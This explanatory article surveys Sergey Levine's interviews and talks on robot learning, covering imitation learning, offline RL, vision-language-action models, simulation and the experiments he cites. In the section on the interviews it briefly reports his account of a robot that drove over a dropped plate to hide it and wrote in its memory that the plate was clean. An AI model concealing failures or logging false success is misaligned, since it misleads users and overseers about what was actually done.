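# Sergey Levine's interviews and talks on reinforcement learning, robots and AI progress

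## Who Sergey Levine is and where he has stated his views

Sergey Levine is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he is a professor. He works on robot learning, in which machines learn physical skills from data instead of following hand-written motion programs. He also co-founded Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that builds general-purpose models for controlling robots. Since 2017 he has explained in podcasts and talks how he thinks machines should learn, why skills that work in one kitchen fail in another, and when he expects robots to be useful.

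Levine earned his first degrees at Stanford in 2009 and his doctorate there in 2014, and joined Berkeley in autumn 2016, according to The Gradient's *Sergey Levine on Robot Learning & Offline RL* (2021). In The Robot Brains Podcast's *Sergey Levine explains the challenges of real world robotics* (2022), he described how the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng drew him into the field. He came to specialize in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to control a robot by trial and error. In *Deep Robotic Learning*, a seminar at Carnegie Mellon University, Levine (2017) explained that robots needed their own methods because the techniques that had worked for recognizing images and speech depend on examples labeled with correct answers, which are hard to get for a robot's movements. In July 2017 he discussed how machines might acquire complex skills autonomously in TWIML's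 *Deep Robotic Learning with Sergey Levine* (2017), the first of his four appearances on that machine-learning podcast. By the end of 2019 his team was presenting twelve papers at a single conference, and in TWIML's *Advancements in Reinforcement Learning with Sergey Levine* (2020) he spoke of machines "out there in the real world, learning continuously through their own experience". After ChatGPT appeared, he discussed how language models and reinforcement learning could help each other in TWIML's *AI Trends 2023* (2023). Since then, the knowledge stored in such models has become much more important in his account of how robots should learn.

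While working at Berkeley, Levine also did research at Google, where much of the groundwork for his company's models took shape. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, counts five roboticists who left Google to co-found Physical Intelligence. In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine said the company had seven founders in total. The other two are Adnan Esmail, who runs hardware, and Lachy Groom, previously an investor. Levine said he left Google because a corporate research lab could produce the ideas but not the engineering effort. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that building a general robot model is "more like the Apollo program than it is a science experiment".

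Levine therefore has a commercial interest in the approach he recommends. He argues that one general model, trained on large amounts of real-world robot data, will beat a collection of specialized systems, and his company, Physical Intelligence, exists to build that model. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that in late October 2026 the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion. Without revenue, it depends on investors' belief in its future. Levine was arguing for robots that learn from their own experience years before the company existed, so his commercial interest does not explain where his views came from. It matters more for his forecasts and for which of the company's results he chooses to discuss.

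### Three ways to learn to wash a plate

A robot arm at a sink might have to wash a plate and put it in the drying rack. A policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, turns images from its cameras into commands for its motors.

In imitation learning, a robot learns from human demonstrations. A worker steers the arm remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera image and the motor command at each instant. Engineers then train a neural network to output the recorded command when it receives the matching image. This training measures only how closely the network matches the worker, not whether the plate is clean. If the worker never dropped a plate, the recordings contain no example of what to do about one on the floor. Most robotic learning systems nonetheless still primarily use demonstrations, Levine wrote in the abstract of a 2026 talk, *Robotic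 Learning with Autonomous Data*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the worker's answers with a score, the reward. Suppose the robot gets 1 for a clean, unbroken plate in the rack and 0 for anything else. It makes many attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which tended to lead to a 1 become more likely. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

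r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sergey Levine*, he gave the same definition in words, as the problem of maximizing utility. Because the score doesn't refer to any human movement, an RL policy can in principle wash plates faster or better than the people who built it.

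Trial and error can damage a robot and its surroundings. In Imbue's *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley* (2023), an episode of the podcast Generally Intelligent, he imagined someone switching on an RL algorithm in a home, where the robot would wave its arm around and "break your window, then break all your dishes, then break itself". Offline RL avoids this during training by learning from a fixed log of past experience instead of new trials. Suppose the log holds a thousand attempts at the plate task, half of them bad. An imitator that copied every attempt would learn the bad ones too. An offline RL algorithm uses the recorded rewards to tell them apart, and can in favorable cases join the good opening of one attempt to the good ending of another. But it must also estimate the value of actions that nobody tried, and it can't test those estimates during training. In *Data-Driven Control*, a talk at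 the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Levine still described RL as hard to unify with training on very large datasets.

### One model for many jobs

All of this concerns a single job. In his June 2024 talk *Robotic Foundation Models*, Levine (2024) contrasted the usual practice of using separate models for pancakes, box picking and trash sorting with adapting one large pretrained model, called a robotic foundation model, to each task. The plate-washing robot would start from a model already trained on handling cups, drawers and shirts, perhaps with quite different arms, and would need only a modest amount of practice with plates.

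Levine's case for generalists over narrow specialists is partly economic. In a remark reproduced in TWIML's *The Robots are Coming*, he said that every new robotics application currently requires someone to start an entire company or research lab around it. The abstract of his Toronto seminar, *Robotics Foundation Models* (2025), adds that any one robot doing any one job is unlikely to yield enough data, so broad skills have to come from elsewhere. He also argued for generalists to an audience of investors in Invest Like the Best's *Sergey Levine* (2026), and he and Ke did so to robot developers in *Robotic Foundation Models*.

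Such a model is supposed to generalize, meaning it should succeed with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Levine pointed out in The Peterman Pod's *Sergey Levine* that no single video can establish this, because generalization has to be judged over many trials. Washing an unfamiliar plate in an unfamiliar kitchen may be harder for a robot than a rehearsed backflip, even if the video is dull.

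### How a vision-language-action model works

Most current robotic foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Google introduced the name in July 2023 with its RT-2 model. Its engineers took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it to write robot commands as numbers. As Lee explains, the model received a camera image and an instruction and produced a short string of integers specifying the gripper's target position, its angle, and how far to open it. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle repeated, dozens of times for one task. The engineers started with a language model so that the robot could use what the model had learned from the web. RT-2 could move a can of Coke to a photograph of Taylor Swift even though Swift wasn't in the robot data.

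Physical Intelligence introduced its first general model, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), in October 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). When Patel asked how it works, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, Levine described the company's then-current model as a vision-language model with a new part attached. At the sink it would run like this:

1. A vision encoder converts the camera images into lists of numbers that a language model can process.
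2. The language model combines these with the instruction, "clean up the kitchen". It can write out intermediate steps, such as picking up the dish and then the sponge.
3. An action module, which Levine calls the action expert, turns the result into continuous motor commands.

He said the third part has to be separate because motor commands, unlike words, are continuous and arrive at high frequency. All the parts still form a single transformer, the type of network behind language models, and it is built on Gemma, Google's openly released language model. Patel said the model has a couple of billion parameters and uses about one second of past input.

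The action expert produces movements by flow matching, a method for turning random numbers into a usable movement. In its common form, engineers take a recorded movement A and an equally long list of random numbers N, and blend them:

X = tA + (1 − t)N

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives X and t, along with information from the images and the instruction, and learns to output the direction A − N, which leads from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working there is no recording, so the action expert starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the direction the network outputs. Suppose the right command is a single number, "move the wrist 4 centimeters", and the random start is −2. The direction is 4 − (−2) = 6, and ten steps, each one-tenth of 6, move the value from −2 to 4.

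A robot can grip a plate by its left edge or its right, and the demonstrations will contain both. A network trained to give one best guess would tend to average them and close its gripper on the flat middle. With flow matching, different random starts lead to different grips, and each can be a sensible one. Levine's own reason for using it was that fine manipulation needs exact, continuous values. In TWIML's *π0* (2025) he also discussed an alternative called FAST, the company's scheme for compressing movements into tokens, the units in which language models read and write, so that a transformer can produce them without a separate diffusion-style module.

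Using one model to control many kinds of robot was simpler than Levine had expected. The model outputs a fixed-length list of numbers, about 38 as he recalled on Automated, which is enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled. For a simpler arm, the engineers fill the unused places with zeros, and the model infers from the camera images which robot it is controlling.

### The interviews and talks

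The table lists his main podcast appearances, with the talks for which a recording, slides or an abstract is public.

| Date | Appearance | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 (posted) | Levine, Carnegie Mellon seminar | Why robot control needs its own learning methods |
| 24 July 2017 | TWIML | His early work on robots that acquire skills autonomously |
| 9 March 2020 | TWIML | Offline RL and imitation learning at his Berkeley lab |
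| 14 July 2020 | Lex Fridman Podcast | First principles: common sense, experience, rewards, simulation |
| 16 September 2021 | The Gradient | Offline RL; biography |
| 5 January 2022 | The Robot Brains Podcast | Early career; the dangers of machines that are not intelligent enough |
| 16 January 2023 | TWIML | RL just after ChatGPT |
| 1 March 2023 | Imbue (Generally Intelligent) | Obstacles to generalization; doubts about simulation |
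| June 2024 | Levine, talk slides | One model per task against one pretrained model |
| 17 February 2025 | TWIML | Design and training of π0 |
| 21 March 2025 | Levine, Toronto seminar | Why scarce data favors general models |
| 12 September 2025 | Dwarkesh Podcast | How VLAs work; his most specific forecast |
| 31 March 2026 | Invest Like the Best | Generalists against specialists |
| 2026 | Levine, ICLR workshop talk | Improving robots with their own experience |
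| 13 May 2026 | Automated | Real-world data; small trial deployments |
| 2026 | Levine, ICML workshop talk | Joining RL to large datasets |
| 2026 (online by 24 August) | The Peterman Pod | State of the field; milestones; China |
| Undated | Levine and Ke, Actuate conference | General models explained to robot developers |

Levine's interviews are good evidence of what he believes but weak evidence of what a robot did, because he speaks without a script and nobody in the room has the experimental record. On Automated, he described a kitchen trial in which the robot dropped a freshly washed plate on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. On The Peterman Pod, he said the robot dropped a plate, drove over it so that it was out of sight, and noted in its written memory that the plate was clean. These may be two trials or two accounts of the same one, and he gave no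 count of such incidents in either interview.

The hosts had little reason to be hostile to Levine. Pieter Abbeel of The Robot Brains is a close collaborator of his. Brian Heater of Automated works for the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body, and Labelbox, which sells training data for robots, sponsored the Dwarkesh episode. Patel did press him, repeatedly asking for a year, although Levine wanted to talk instead about the point at which deployed robots start improving from their own experience. Levine offered "single-digit years". Patel said he would narrow the range by binary search and asked whether the median was more than five. Levine replied, "I think five is a good median."

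The episode notes summarize this exchange as a median estimate of 2030 for robots that run households entirely autonomously. The arithmetic is right, but the notes omit Levine's reluctance and his condition that "we're a bit lucky and everything kind of goes as planned".

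## His arguments on reinforcement learning, prior knowledge and simulation

### Why copying is not enough

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning optimize different quantities. In imitation learning, engineers look for the policy π that gives the highest probability to the actions in the demonstrations:

maximize Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the demonstrator's action, and the sum covers every recorded step. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. That expectation covers the situations the policy brings about, whereas in imitation learning every situation comes from the demonstrator. A policy trained by imitation can therefore match its demonstrations almost perfectly and still do badly, because a small slip can take the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went.

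Suppose a dishwashing policy slips once in a thousand steps and can't recover, because nobody demonstrated a recovery. The robot gets through a 100-step plate without a slip about 90% of the time, and a full sink of 1,000 steps 37% of the time. The average time spent off course grows faster than the task, from about 5 steps in a 100-step task to about 19 in a 200-step task. For a small error rate ε and a task of T steps, it is close to εT²/2, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the time off course. Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). In his Berkeley lectures, Levine illustrates the problem with a tightrope walker, who can't recover from one wrong step.

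This is a worst case, because demonstrations can include recoveries, and a large collection will include many by accident. Levine told Patel about a laundry-folding robot that pulled two shirts out of the bin, started folding one, and threw the other back when it got in the way. The company had trained its models by imitation, and nobody had planned to teach them to do this. Compounding errors are therefore at least as much a reason to collect varied demonstrations as a reason to switch to RL.

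His other objection to copying applies however much data there is. He told Imbue in 2023 that purely supervised methods can at best emulate human behavior, and that RL is needed to improve on it. One of his examples was a program that helps someone fix a graphics driver. To learn to ask which operating system the person has, the program must connect that question with a repair several turns later. If it learns by copying conversations with mediocre helpers, it will be mediocre too.

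In the same interview, Levine repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's joke that simulation is "doomed to succeed", meaning that robots always work in simulation and then fail outside it. Glen Berseth, a former postdoc of Levine's, had applied the line to imitation learning, and Levine agreed. He said imitation is easy to get working and looks "deceptively effective" until the task is one that people do badly. The title of the Imbue episode uses only the line about simulation, which makes Brooks's remark look like Levine's own.

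### Learning from recordings without new trials

In these years, Levine preferred offline RL, which trains on recorded data, as the way to move beyond imitation. When Lex Fridman suggested in 2020 that people bring an iceberg of hidden knowledge to any new task, Levine adopted the metaphor. He said a robot would get about 99% of what it needs from prior experience, through offline RL, and the last 1% from fiddling with the lock on a particular door.

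To see how recordings can yield something better than any one of them, take two attempts at the plate task. In attempt A the robot scrubs the plate quickly, in two steps, then lets go too early and breaks it, for a reward of 0. In attempt B it takes six steps to scrub and then lowers the plate gently into the rack, for a reward of 1. An imitator trained on both will break the plate about half the time, and one trained only on the success will always be slow. An offline RL algorithm instead estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, using the rule

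Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ possible there. Let γ be 0.9. Holding a clean plate over the rack is worth 1, because attempt B shows that lowering it earns 1. Quick scrubbing reaches that point in two steps, so it is worth 0.9² = 0.81, while slow scrubbing is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The resulting policy scrubs as in A and finishes as in B, a combination that nobody recorded. Real camera images never match exactly, so this joining works only if the network gives similar values to similar views.

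The maximum in that rule is also the weak point. Suppose no recording shows the robot tossing the plate at the rack. A toss would break the plate, but the network still outputs a value for tossing, say 1.3. The rule picks that value because it is the highest and passes the error backward, so quick scrubbing now looks worth 0.81 × 1.3, or about 1.05, which is more than any attempt can earn. In live trials, the robot would toss a plate and break it, and the algorithm would lower the estimate, but a fixed log contains no toss that could correct it.

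Levine's own illustration was a car. If every recording shows cars staying on the road, he said to Imbue, then the data can't answer what would happen if the car went into the ditch, and the correct policy is to stay out of it. But a policy that never departs from the recordings can't improve on them either. He called this "a very delicate balance". His group's best-known attempt to strike it is Conservative Q-Learning, by his student Aviral Kumar and colleagues, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training error:

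penalty = α × (average Q of the actions the network rates highly − average Q of the recorded actions)

Training then lowers high values for actions that don't appear in the recordings and keeps up the values of actions that somebody took. If the penalty reduces the toss's value from 1.3 to 0.6, lowering the plate once again has the highest value. The constant α sets the degree of pessimism. If it is too small, the unsupported high values remain, and if it is too large, the method stays so close to the recorded actions that it amounts to imitation.

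In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), Kumar, Hong, Singh and Levine compared offline RL with behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation, and found that the better choice depends on the task. Offline RL can do better even on expert data if many different actions would work at most moments and only a few moments are critical, because rewards help to show which moments those are. Copying is hard to beat when almost every moment requires one exact action and experts have recorded it. The researchers also proved that offline RL on sufficiently noisy, mediocre data can beat imitation of an expert, especially on long tasks. Their experiments in robotic manipulation, mazes and Atari games supported the theory.

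Levine described another difficulty to Imbue. Supervised training reduces a fixed measure of error step by step, but value-based RL trains a network toward targets that the network itself helped to compute, so the targets move. In supervised learning, very large networks tend to settle on simple solutions that generalize, for reasons that theorists only partly understand. In RL this tendency seems to go wrong, and the network either amplifies the noise in its own early estimates or throws away too much detail. Levine's students and their Google collaborators found that larger networks, perhaps twice the size that intuition from supervised learning would suggest, helped on Atari games. Levine guessed that they help because the network has to represent all the half-good behaviors on the way to the best one, and these may be more complicated than the best one.

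He said that when his group began this work in 2019 "nothing worked", and that by 2023 it had respectable algorithms. RL was still much harder to run at scale than imitation, which partly explains the order in which his company later used the two methods.

### From a blank slate to prior knowledge

In his early interviews, Levine was confident in what a machine could learn for itself. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he agreed, in spirit, that learning from scratch could solve the general problem of robotics without human rules and heuristics. He argued that nobody needs to program gravity into a robot, because the robot can learn it from the fact that everything it drops falls. It would learn "Newton's version, not Einstein's", and that would be enough. He also suspected that common sense comes from having to get things done in the world. On this view, a captioning program can mistake a person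 in a fur coat for a teddy bear because it has never had to keep warm in winter.

Three years later he told Imbue that he was "very skeptical" that language would keep driving progress in AI over the long term. He argued that many animals don't speak yet are far more capable than any robot, and that language models might have succeeded simply because the internet is full of text. But he already saw a practical use for them. A robot sent for a glass of milk could learn from a language model that milk is in the fridge, the fridge is in the kitchen, and the kitchen is probably down the hall.

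By 2026 his emphasis had changed. When The Peterman Pod asked what advice he would give his younger self, he said to "take prior knowledge more seriously." He said he had shared the common hope that since people learn from scratch, robots might too. Google's grasping project had taught robot arms to pick up objects from scratch, but it proved a poor starting point for harder tasks. The comparison with people had also been misleading. A person assembling IKEA furniture has seen furniture before, while a robot starting from scratch has no information about what the finished product is for. The robot's problem is therefore harder than any a person or animal has to solve.

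He still argued that monkeys manage without language, but he said they learn by watching other monkeys, which is also prior knowledge. He had underrated the value of knowledge from outside the robot's own experience, and language is one convenient source of it. His iceberg analogy in the 2020 interview was already a theory of prior knowledge, but he speculated then that a machine might need to build that knowledge by acting in the world, and he left open whether internet data could provide it.

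In 2025, Patel asked Levine why his company was training its models only by imitation when he had lectured on the advantages of RL over imitation. Levine replied that learning from one's own experience takes far too long without some prior knowledge. Supervised training supplies that knowledge, and RL comes afterward. Language models were trained in the same order, first to predict text and then with RL.

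A policy's starting point can determine whether it learns at all. In a task with ten stages and a reward only at the end, an untrained policy that gets each stage right one time in ten will succeed once in ten billion attempts, so in practice it never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. A pretrained policy that gets each stage right eight times in ten will succeed about once in nine attempts, which gives the robot successes and failures to compare within an afternoon. Levine made a related point on Automated. Borrowing the term "zone of proximal development" from child psychology, he said a robot learns best from tasks just beyond what it can already do.

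### What text leaves out

Levine uses Moravec's paradox to explain why prior knowledge from the internet leaves out so much about physical skills. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. A computer does calculus easily but struggles to drink from a cup of water. In 2020 Levine treated the paradox mainly as a clue that AI research was missing something. Talking to Imbue in 2023, he connected it with data. People find throwing a football so easy that nobody writes down which muscles to use. Internet text therefore has the least information about the skills machines are worst at, and robots have to get their basic physical skills from another source.

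In 2025 he applied the paradox to memory. Patel was surprised that a robot could fold shorts using only about one second of past input, and Levine called this Moravec's paradox in disguise. He argued that people associate memory with difficult work like long mathematical proofs, but an Olympic swimmer in mid-race barely needs it because the skill is so well practiced. He concluded that robots should get dexterity right first and that longer memory, reasoning and planning could come later. This is a reasonable research priority, but the argument only covers well-rehearsed skills. A robot that has to remember which plates it has washed needs more than a second of past input, and Levine said in the same answer that memory would matter too.

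### Sutton's case for experience alone

Two weeks after Levine's conversation with Patel, the same podcast carried a strong argument against Levine's order of training. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued that language models are the wrong foundation. They learn to predict what a person would write, but they have no goal in the outside world and so, in his view, no ground truth for telling right actions from wrong ones. He rejected the suggestion that they provide a useful starting point for learning from experience. He said that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and he expected systems that learn from experience alone to eventually outperform those that begin with human knowledge.

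Sutton's prediction extends his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he observed that general methods able to use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. Levine admires the essay but draws a different conclusion from it. He complained to Imbue that people cite it in favor of bigger models and more data, when Sutton recommended learning *and* planning. Learning finds the patterns in the data, and planning, in which Levine includes RL, finds actions better than the average ones in those patterns. He had earlier concluded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if general methods plus data win, researchers should build machines that collect their own experience.

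Levine and Sutton therefore agree on where robots should end up but disagree about how they should start. For today's robots, Levine's argument is stronger. Programs that mastered board games without human examples could play millions of games quickly because the rules gave them a perfect simulator. A robot's attempts take longer and can break things, and when rewards are rare, a robot that starts from nothing needs a great many attempts to learn. Sutton's warning matters more over the long term. A policy that begins by copying people picks up their detours and habits, and later RL may refine those habits without ever replacing them. Human demonstrations may also be impossible for some robots. In the Imbue interview, Levine himself imagined a home robot made of a hundred small flying machines, and nobody can demonstrate how to clean a house with such a body.

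### Simulators and other substitutes

Robots need a great deal of experience, which is hard to collect in the real world, but Levine has resisted generating it in simulation since at least 2020. He told Fridman that year that simulation was a pragmatic tool, but that any part of a system built by people, and not improved by data, "will eventually be the thing that holds it back". He also found it odd to suppose that building a universe might be easier than building a brain. Simulation also hides some of the hardest problems, because broken dishes can be reset and the program always has a reward that someone wrote in.

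He also told Imbue that robots in wide use would produce so much data that there would be less reason to simulate it. He argued that if engineers understand a situation well enough to simulate it accurately, it may not be where learning is most needed, and that nobody teaches a computer to write by simulating fingers and vocal cords. Still, he said he might well explore simulation if he were starting a company that day, and he classed both simulation and imitation as pragmatic methods. The company he later helped start built its models on imitation of real robots.

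Pilots seem to be a counterexample, since they learn a great deal in flight simulators, and Levine has given two explanations. He told Patel that a pilot in a simulator is trying to learn to fly an airplane and knows that passengers' lives will depend on it. A model trained on a mixture of simulated and real data has no such aim and just has two things to master, like someone who plays a flying game for its own sake and later finds himself in a real cockpit. On The Peterman Pod, he said that the pilot has lived in the physical world and can fill in whatever the simulator leaves out. From both explanations, he concludes that engineers should first train a model on plenty of real robot data, after which simulation and human video will be much more useful to it. He sees a precedent in language models, which benefit from synthetic text because they were first trained on so much real text.

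Patel suggested getting around this by rewarding a model directly for choosing simulated practice that improves its real-world performance. Levine objected that any such scheme still needs a way to train for the real task.

In *Sporks of AGI*, a 2025 essay, Levine extended the argument to all "surrogate" data, including human videos and movements recorded with hand-held grippers. He argues that such data helps only where it overlaps with what the robot will encounter, and that this overlap shrinks as models become more powerful, because they get better at distinguishing surrogate data from real data. Engineers can prevent the model from distinguishing them, but this also removes information it could have used. He accepts surrogate data only as a supplement to real data.

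One reader of the essay objected that its main claim is close to a tautology, because real data is obviously the best training data, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player, for example, can build most of a game on drills and then move on to real opponents. Another reader pointed out that simulators might improve faster than models learn to distinguish simulation from reality, and proposed measuring whether a model really does get worse as the synthetic share of its data rises. These are good objections. Levine argues for more real data but doesn't give a ratio of real to synthetic data, which a developer needs to decide how to spend a budget.

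### Video, goals and "what if" questions

Models that predict video haven't gained the broad abilities that came from predicting text, although video looks like a more promising substitute because it shows the real world and there is an enormous amount of it. Levine's 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* attributes this to text being a product of human thought, so that a model that learns to predict it picks up some of the results of that thought, like the shadows on the wall in Plato's story.

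Levine told Patel that the task of prediction doesn't show what is important. Someone trying to predict everything that will happen in view of a camera pointed out of a window could spend decades on the movement of ice particles in the clouds and never get to how pedestrians behave in crowds. Writers have already made that selection for text. A robot with a job to do gets a similar focus from its goal, just as people absorbed in a task can fail to see things right in front of them. A person who watches sports recordings for a year and only then learns that he must play tennis has mostly wasted the year, because he didn't know what to look for.

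This is an argument by analogy. A goal can also narrow a model's attention too far, so a robot focused on plates may miss the child behind it. Levine told Patel that he didn't consider goals a "silver bullet".

Levine told Fridman in 2020 and Patel in 2025 that a good decision requires an answer to a counterfactual question, "If I did this instead of that, would it be better?" His views on RL, simulation and video rest on this claim. A robot can answer the question by playing out both actions in a simulator, by using a learned model of the world to predict the situation each would lead to, or by using a value function such as Q to give each action a number without predicting images. Levine considers these methods interchangeable as long as the comparison is correct, so he does not think a robot has to predict images.

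A value function and a model of the world can serve the same purpose in a single decision. But a value function is tied to the reward it was trained on, so a robot told to stack plates instead of racking them needs a new one. A world model can handle both tasks, but it has to get many more details right. Both fail on actions unlike anything in the data. Levine also said that any kind of imagined practice lets a system rehearse and compare actions but can't add new information about the world. That information has to come from outside, either from a person who writes the physics into a simulator or from experience.

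### The case of walking robots

Legged robots have learned a great deal in simulators whose physics people wrote by hand. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee and colleagues trained a four-legged robot's walking policy entirely in simulation, and the robot then crossed mud, snow and running water, none of which the simulator had included. Levine co-authored *Learning Agile Robotic Locomotion Skills by Imitating Animals* (2020), whose robot dog learned its gaits in simulation and then adapted them to its real body. Jang (2021), in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized*, wrote that his team at Google used simulation in nearly every area it studied. He listed the usual advantages: results are easier to reproduce, nobody gets hurt during learning, and there is no fleet of thousands of robots wearing out at different rates.

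Levine's best answer to simulation's success with walking is a distinction he drew on The Peterman Pod, though he didn't mention simulation there. A robot doing a backflip on flat ground mostly has to deal with its own body, while one picking up a coffee cup has to deal with the rest of the world. Engineers can simulate the robot's body closely because they built it, but they can't list in advance every cup, bag and half-open drawer in other people's kitchens. On this view, simulators should work well for walking, and their success there is little evidence that they would work for housework.

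The distinction explains a lot, but some cases don't fit it. Jang's list included manipulation, and he noted heavy use of simulation for five-fingered hands. Levine also conceded to Imbue that hybrid grasping systems, which combine deep learning with depth sensing and simulation, had come to work better than the one his team at Google had trained only on real attempts.

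## The robot experiments he cites as evidence

Levine makes two testable claims about general robot models. The first is that a model trained on a broad range of tasks will outperform a specialized model at that model's own task. On The Peterman Pod he compared this with machine translation, where a general language model does better than a program built only to translate. He said a company that wants a warehouse robot should therefore also collect data on putting away silverware in kitchens, even if that sounds bizarre to people in the warehouse business.

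He also claims that once the training data is varied enough, a model starts to combine skills in ways nobody showed it, which researchers call compositional generalization. The example he gave Patel came from one of his students. Dictionaries use the International Phonetic Alphabet to show how single words are pronounced, and hardly anyone writes longer texts in it. But a language model will write a whole recipe in it on request, because it has learned how to spell words phonetically and how recipes go. By analogy, a robot that can open containers and pick up vegetables should be able to load an air fryer.

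A generalist can also outperform a specialist for reasons unrelated to the breadth of its training, such as a bigger network or a better algorithm. A fair test trains the specialist with the same network and all the data for its own task. Only some of the experiments Levine cites do this.

### The grasping robots of 2016

The oldest experiment began with no prior knowledge of objects. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes how between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google made more than 800,000 attempts over two months to pick household and office objects out of bins. A neural network used the camera image to estimate the probability that a proposed gripper movement, followed by closing the fingers, would pick something up. The robots labeled their own attempts, counting one as a success if the fingers didn't close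 fully or if photographs of the bin before and after dropping the object differed.

To choose a movement, the controller sampled 64 candidates, kept the 6 with the highest estimates, and sampled again around those, for three rounds. It repeated this two to five times a second, so the arm could adjust when an object rolled away.

On objects absent from training, the system failed in 20% of 100 attempts, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system that used a depth camera. When the researchers left each grasped object out of the bin, the learned system failed in 17.5% of the first 30 attempts and the hand-designed system in 50.8%. The hand-designed system was at a disadvantage here because its camera was about a meter from the table and couldn't make out small, flat objects. The learned system improved with data, and failed 47.5% of the time when trained on only roughly the first eighth of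 the training attempts. The later training attempts were also longer and more successful, however, so the full dataset was better as well as larger.

On The Peterman Pod, Levine summarized the project's result as "Now I can pick up anything, but so what?" In tests, the system still missed about one object in five or six, and Levine and colleagues expected it to do badly on shelves or with a very different robot. The narrow task probably did as much to keep the project from leading further as learning from scratch, which Levine blames. Each attempt taught the network only about whether closing the gripper would pick something up, not what to do with the object afterward.

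### Pooling data from many labs

Levine says an experiment that addressed this narrowness helped convince him to start the company. He told Automated that he and his colleagues asked 33 other labs to donate their data, trained one model on all of it, and sent the model to the labs to compare with their own systems. He said it was 50% better on average.

For *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) collected more than a million recorded robot episodes from 22 kinds of robot. They trained their models on data from 9 kinds of robot arm, since the collection was still growing. The 50% figure is for a small model called RT-1-X. They tested it on five tasks for which the labs had little data, such as routing cables and opening doors, and it beat the lab's own method on four of them. Its average success rate was also 50% higher than that of the same network trained on each lab's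 data alone, so the improvement came from the pooled data. This is a relative increase, so going from 40% to 60% would count as 50% better.

The small generalist lost where a lab already had plenty of data. The table shows success rates on the two largest datasets, one of which the researchers tested at two universities.

| Place of test | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, same network, pooled data | RT-2-X, much larger network, pooled data |
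|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the small network lacked the capacity to absorb so much varied data. RT-2-X did better, but it had 55 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), compared with 35 million for RT-1, and had also been trained on images and text from the web, so its better results at Stanford can't be attributed to pooling data alone.

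The evidence on combining skills is cleaner, because the researchers compared two models of the same size. They tested a Google robot on skills that appeared only in recordings of a different, smaller arm. The model trained on the Google robot's data succeeded 27.3% of the time, and the one trained on pooled data succeeded 75.8% of the time. When they removed the smaller arm's recordings from the pool, success fell to 42.8%. Pooling made almost no difference to the robot's success with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds (62% without it, 61% with it), probably because knowledge from the web already helped with those.

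Levine was struck that a model his team had "never run on their robot before" could beat systems that researchers had spent a long time tuning. But the pooled training data included each lab's own recordings of its robot doing the task. O'Neill and colleagues didn't test the model on robots absent from the data.

### Adding videos of people

As evidence that robot data should come first, Levine cites a project by his colleague Suraj Nair and Simar Kareer of Georgia Tech. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, put cameras on people's heads and wrists and recorded 14 hours of them doing four tasks. Software tracked their hands and converted the movements into the same format as a robot gripper's. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5, a general model from Levine's company, on equal parts human video and robot data for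 the most similar task. For each task, only the human videos showed what the researchers were testing.

| Task | Shown only in the human videos | Score without human video | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by color | 57% | 78% |

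The researchers repeated the experiment with models that had first trained on different amounts of robot data. The human videos didn't help when that data was absent or covered only a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks, but they helped a good deal when it covered three-quarters or more. The difference was clearest in egg sorting, where more robot data alone barely improved performance because no robot recording contained any sorting, yet it made the model much better at learning to sort from the human videos.

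On The Peterman Pod, Levine emphasized that the model's internal representations of human and robot experience were separate when it had little robot data, but "just line up perfectly" according to the task when it had a lot of data from many robots. Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned the model on both kinds of data, then reported increasing overlap between them in a two-dimensional plot of its internal features. Such plots can distort distances, so the rise in task scores is stronger evidence than the plot.

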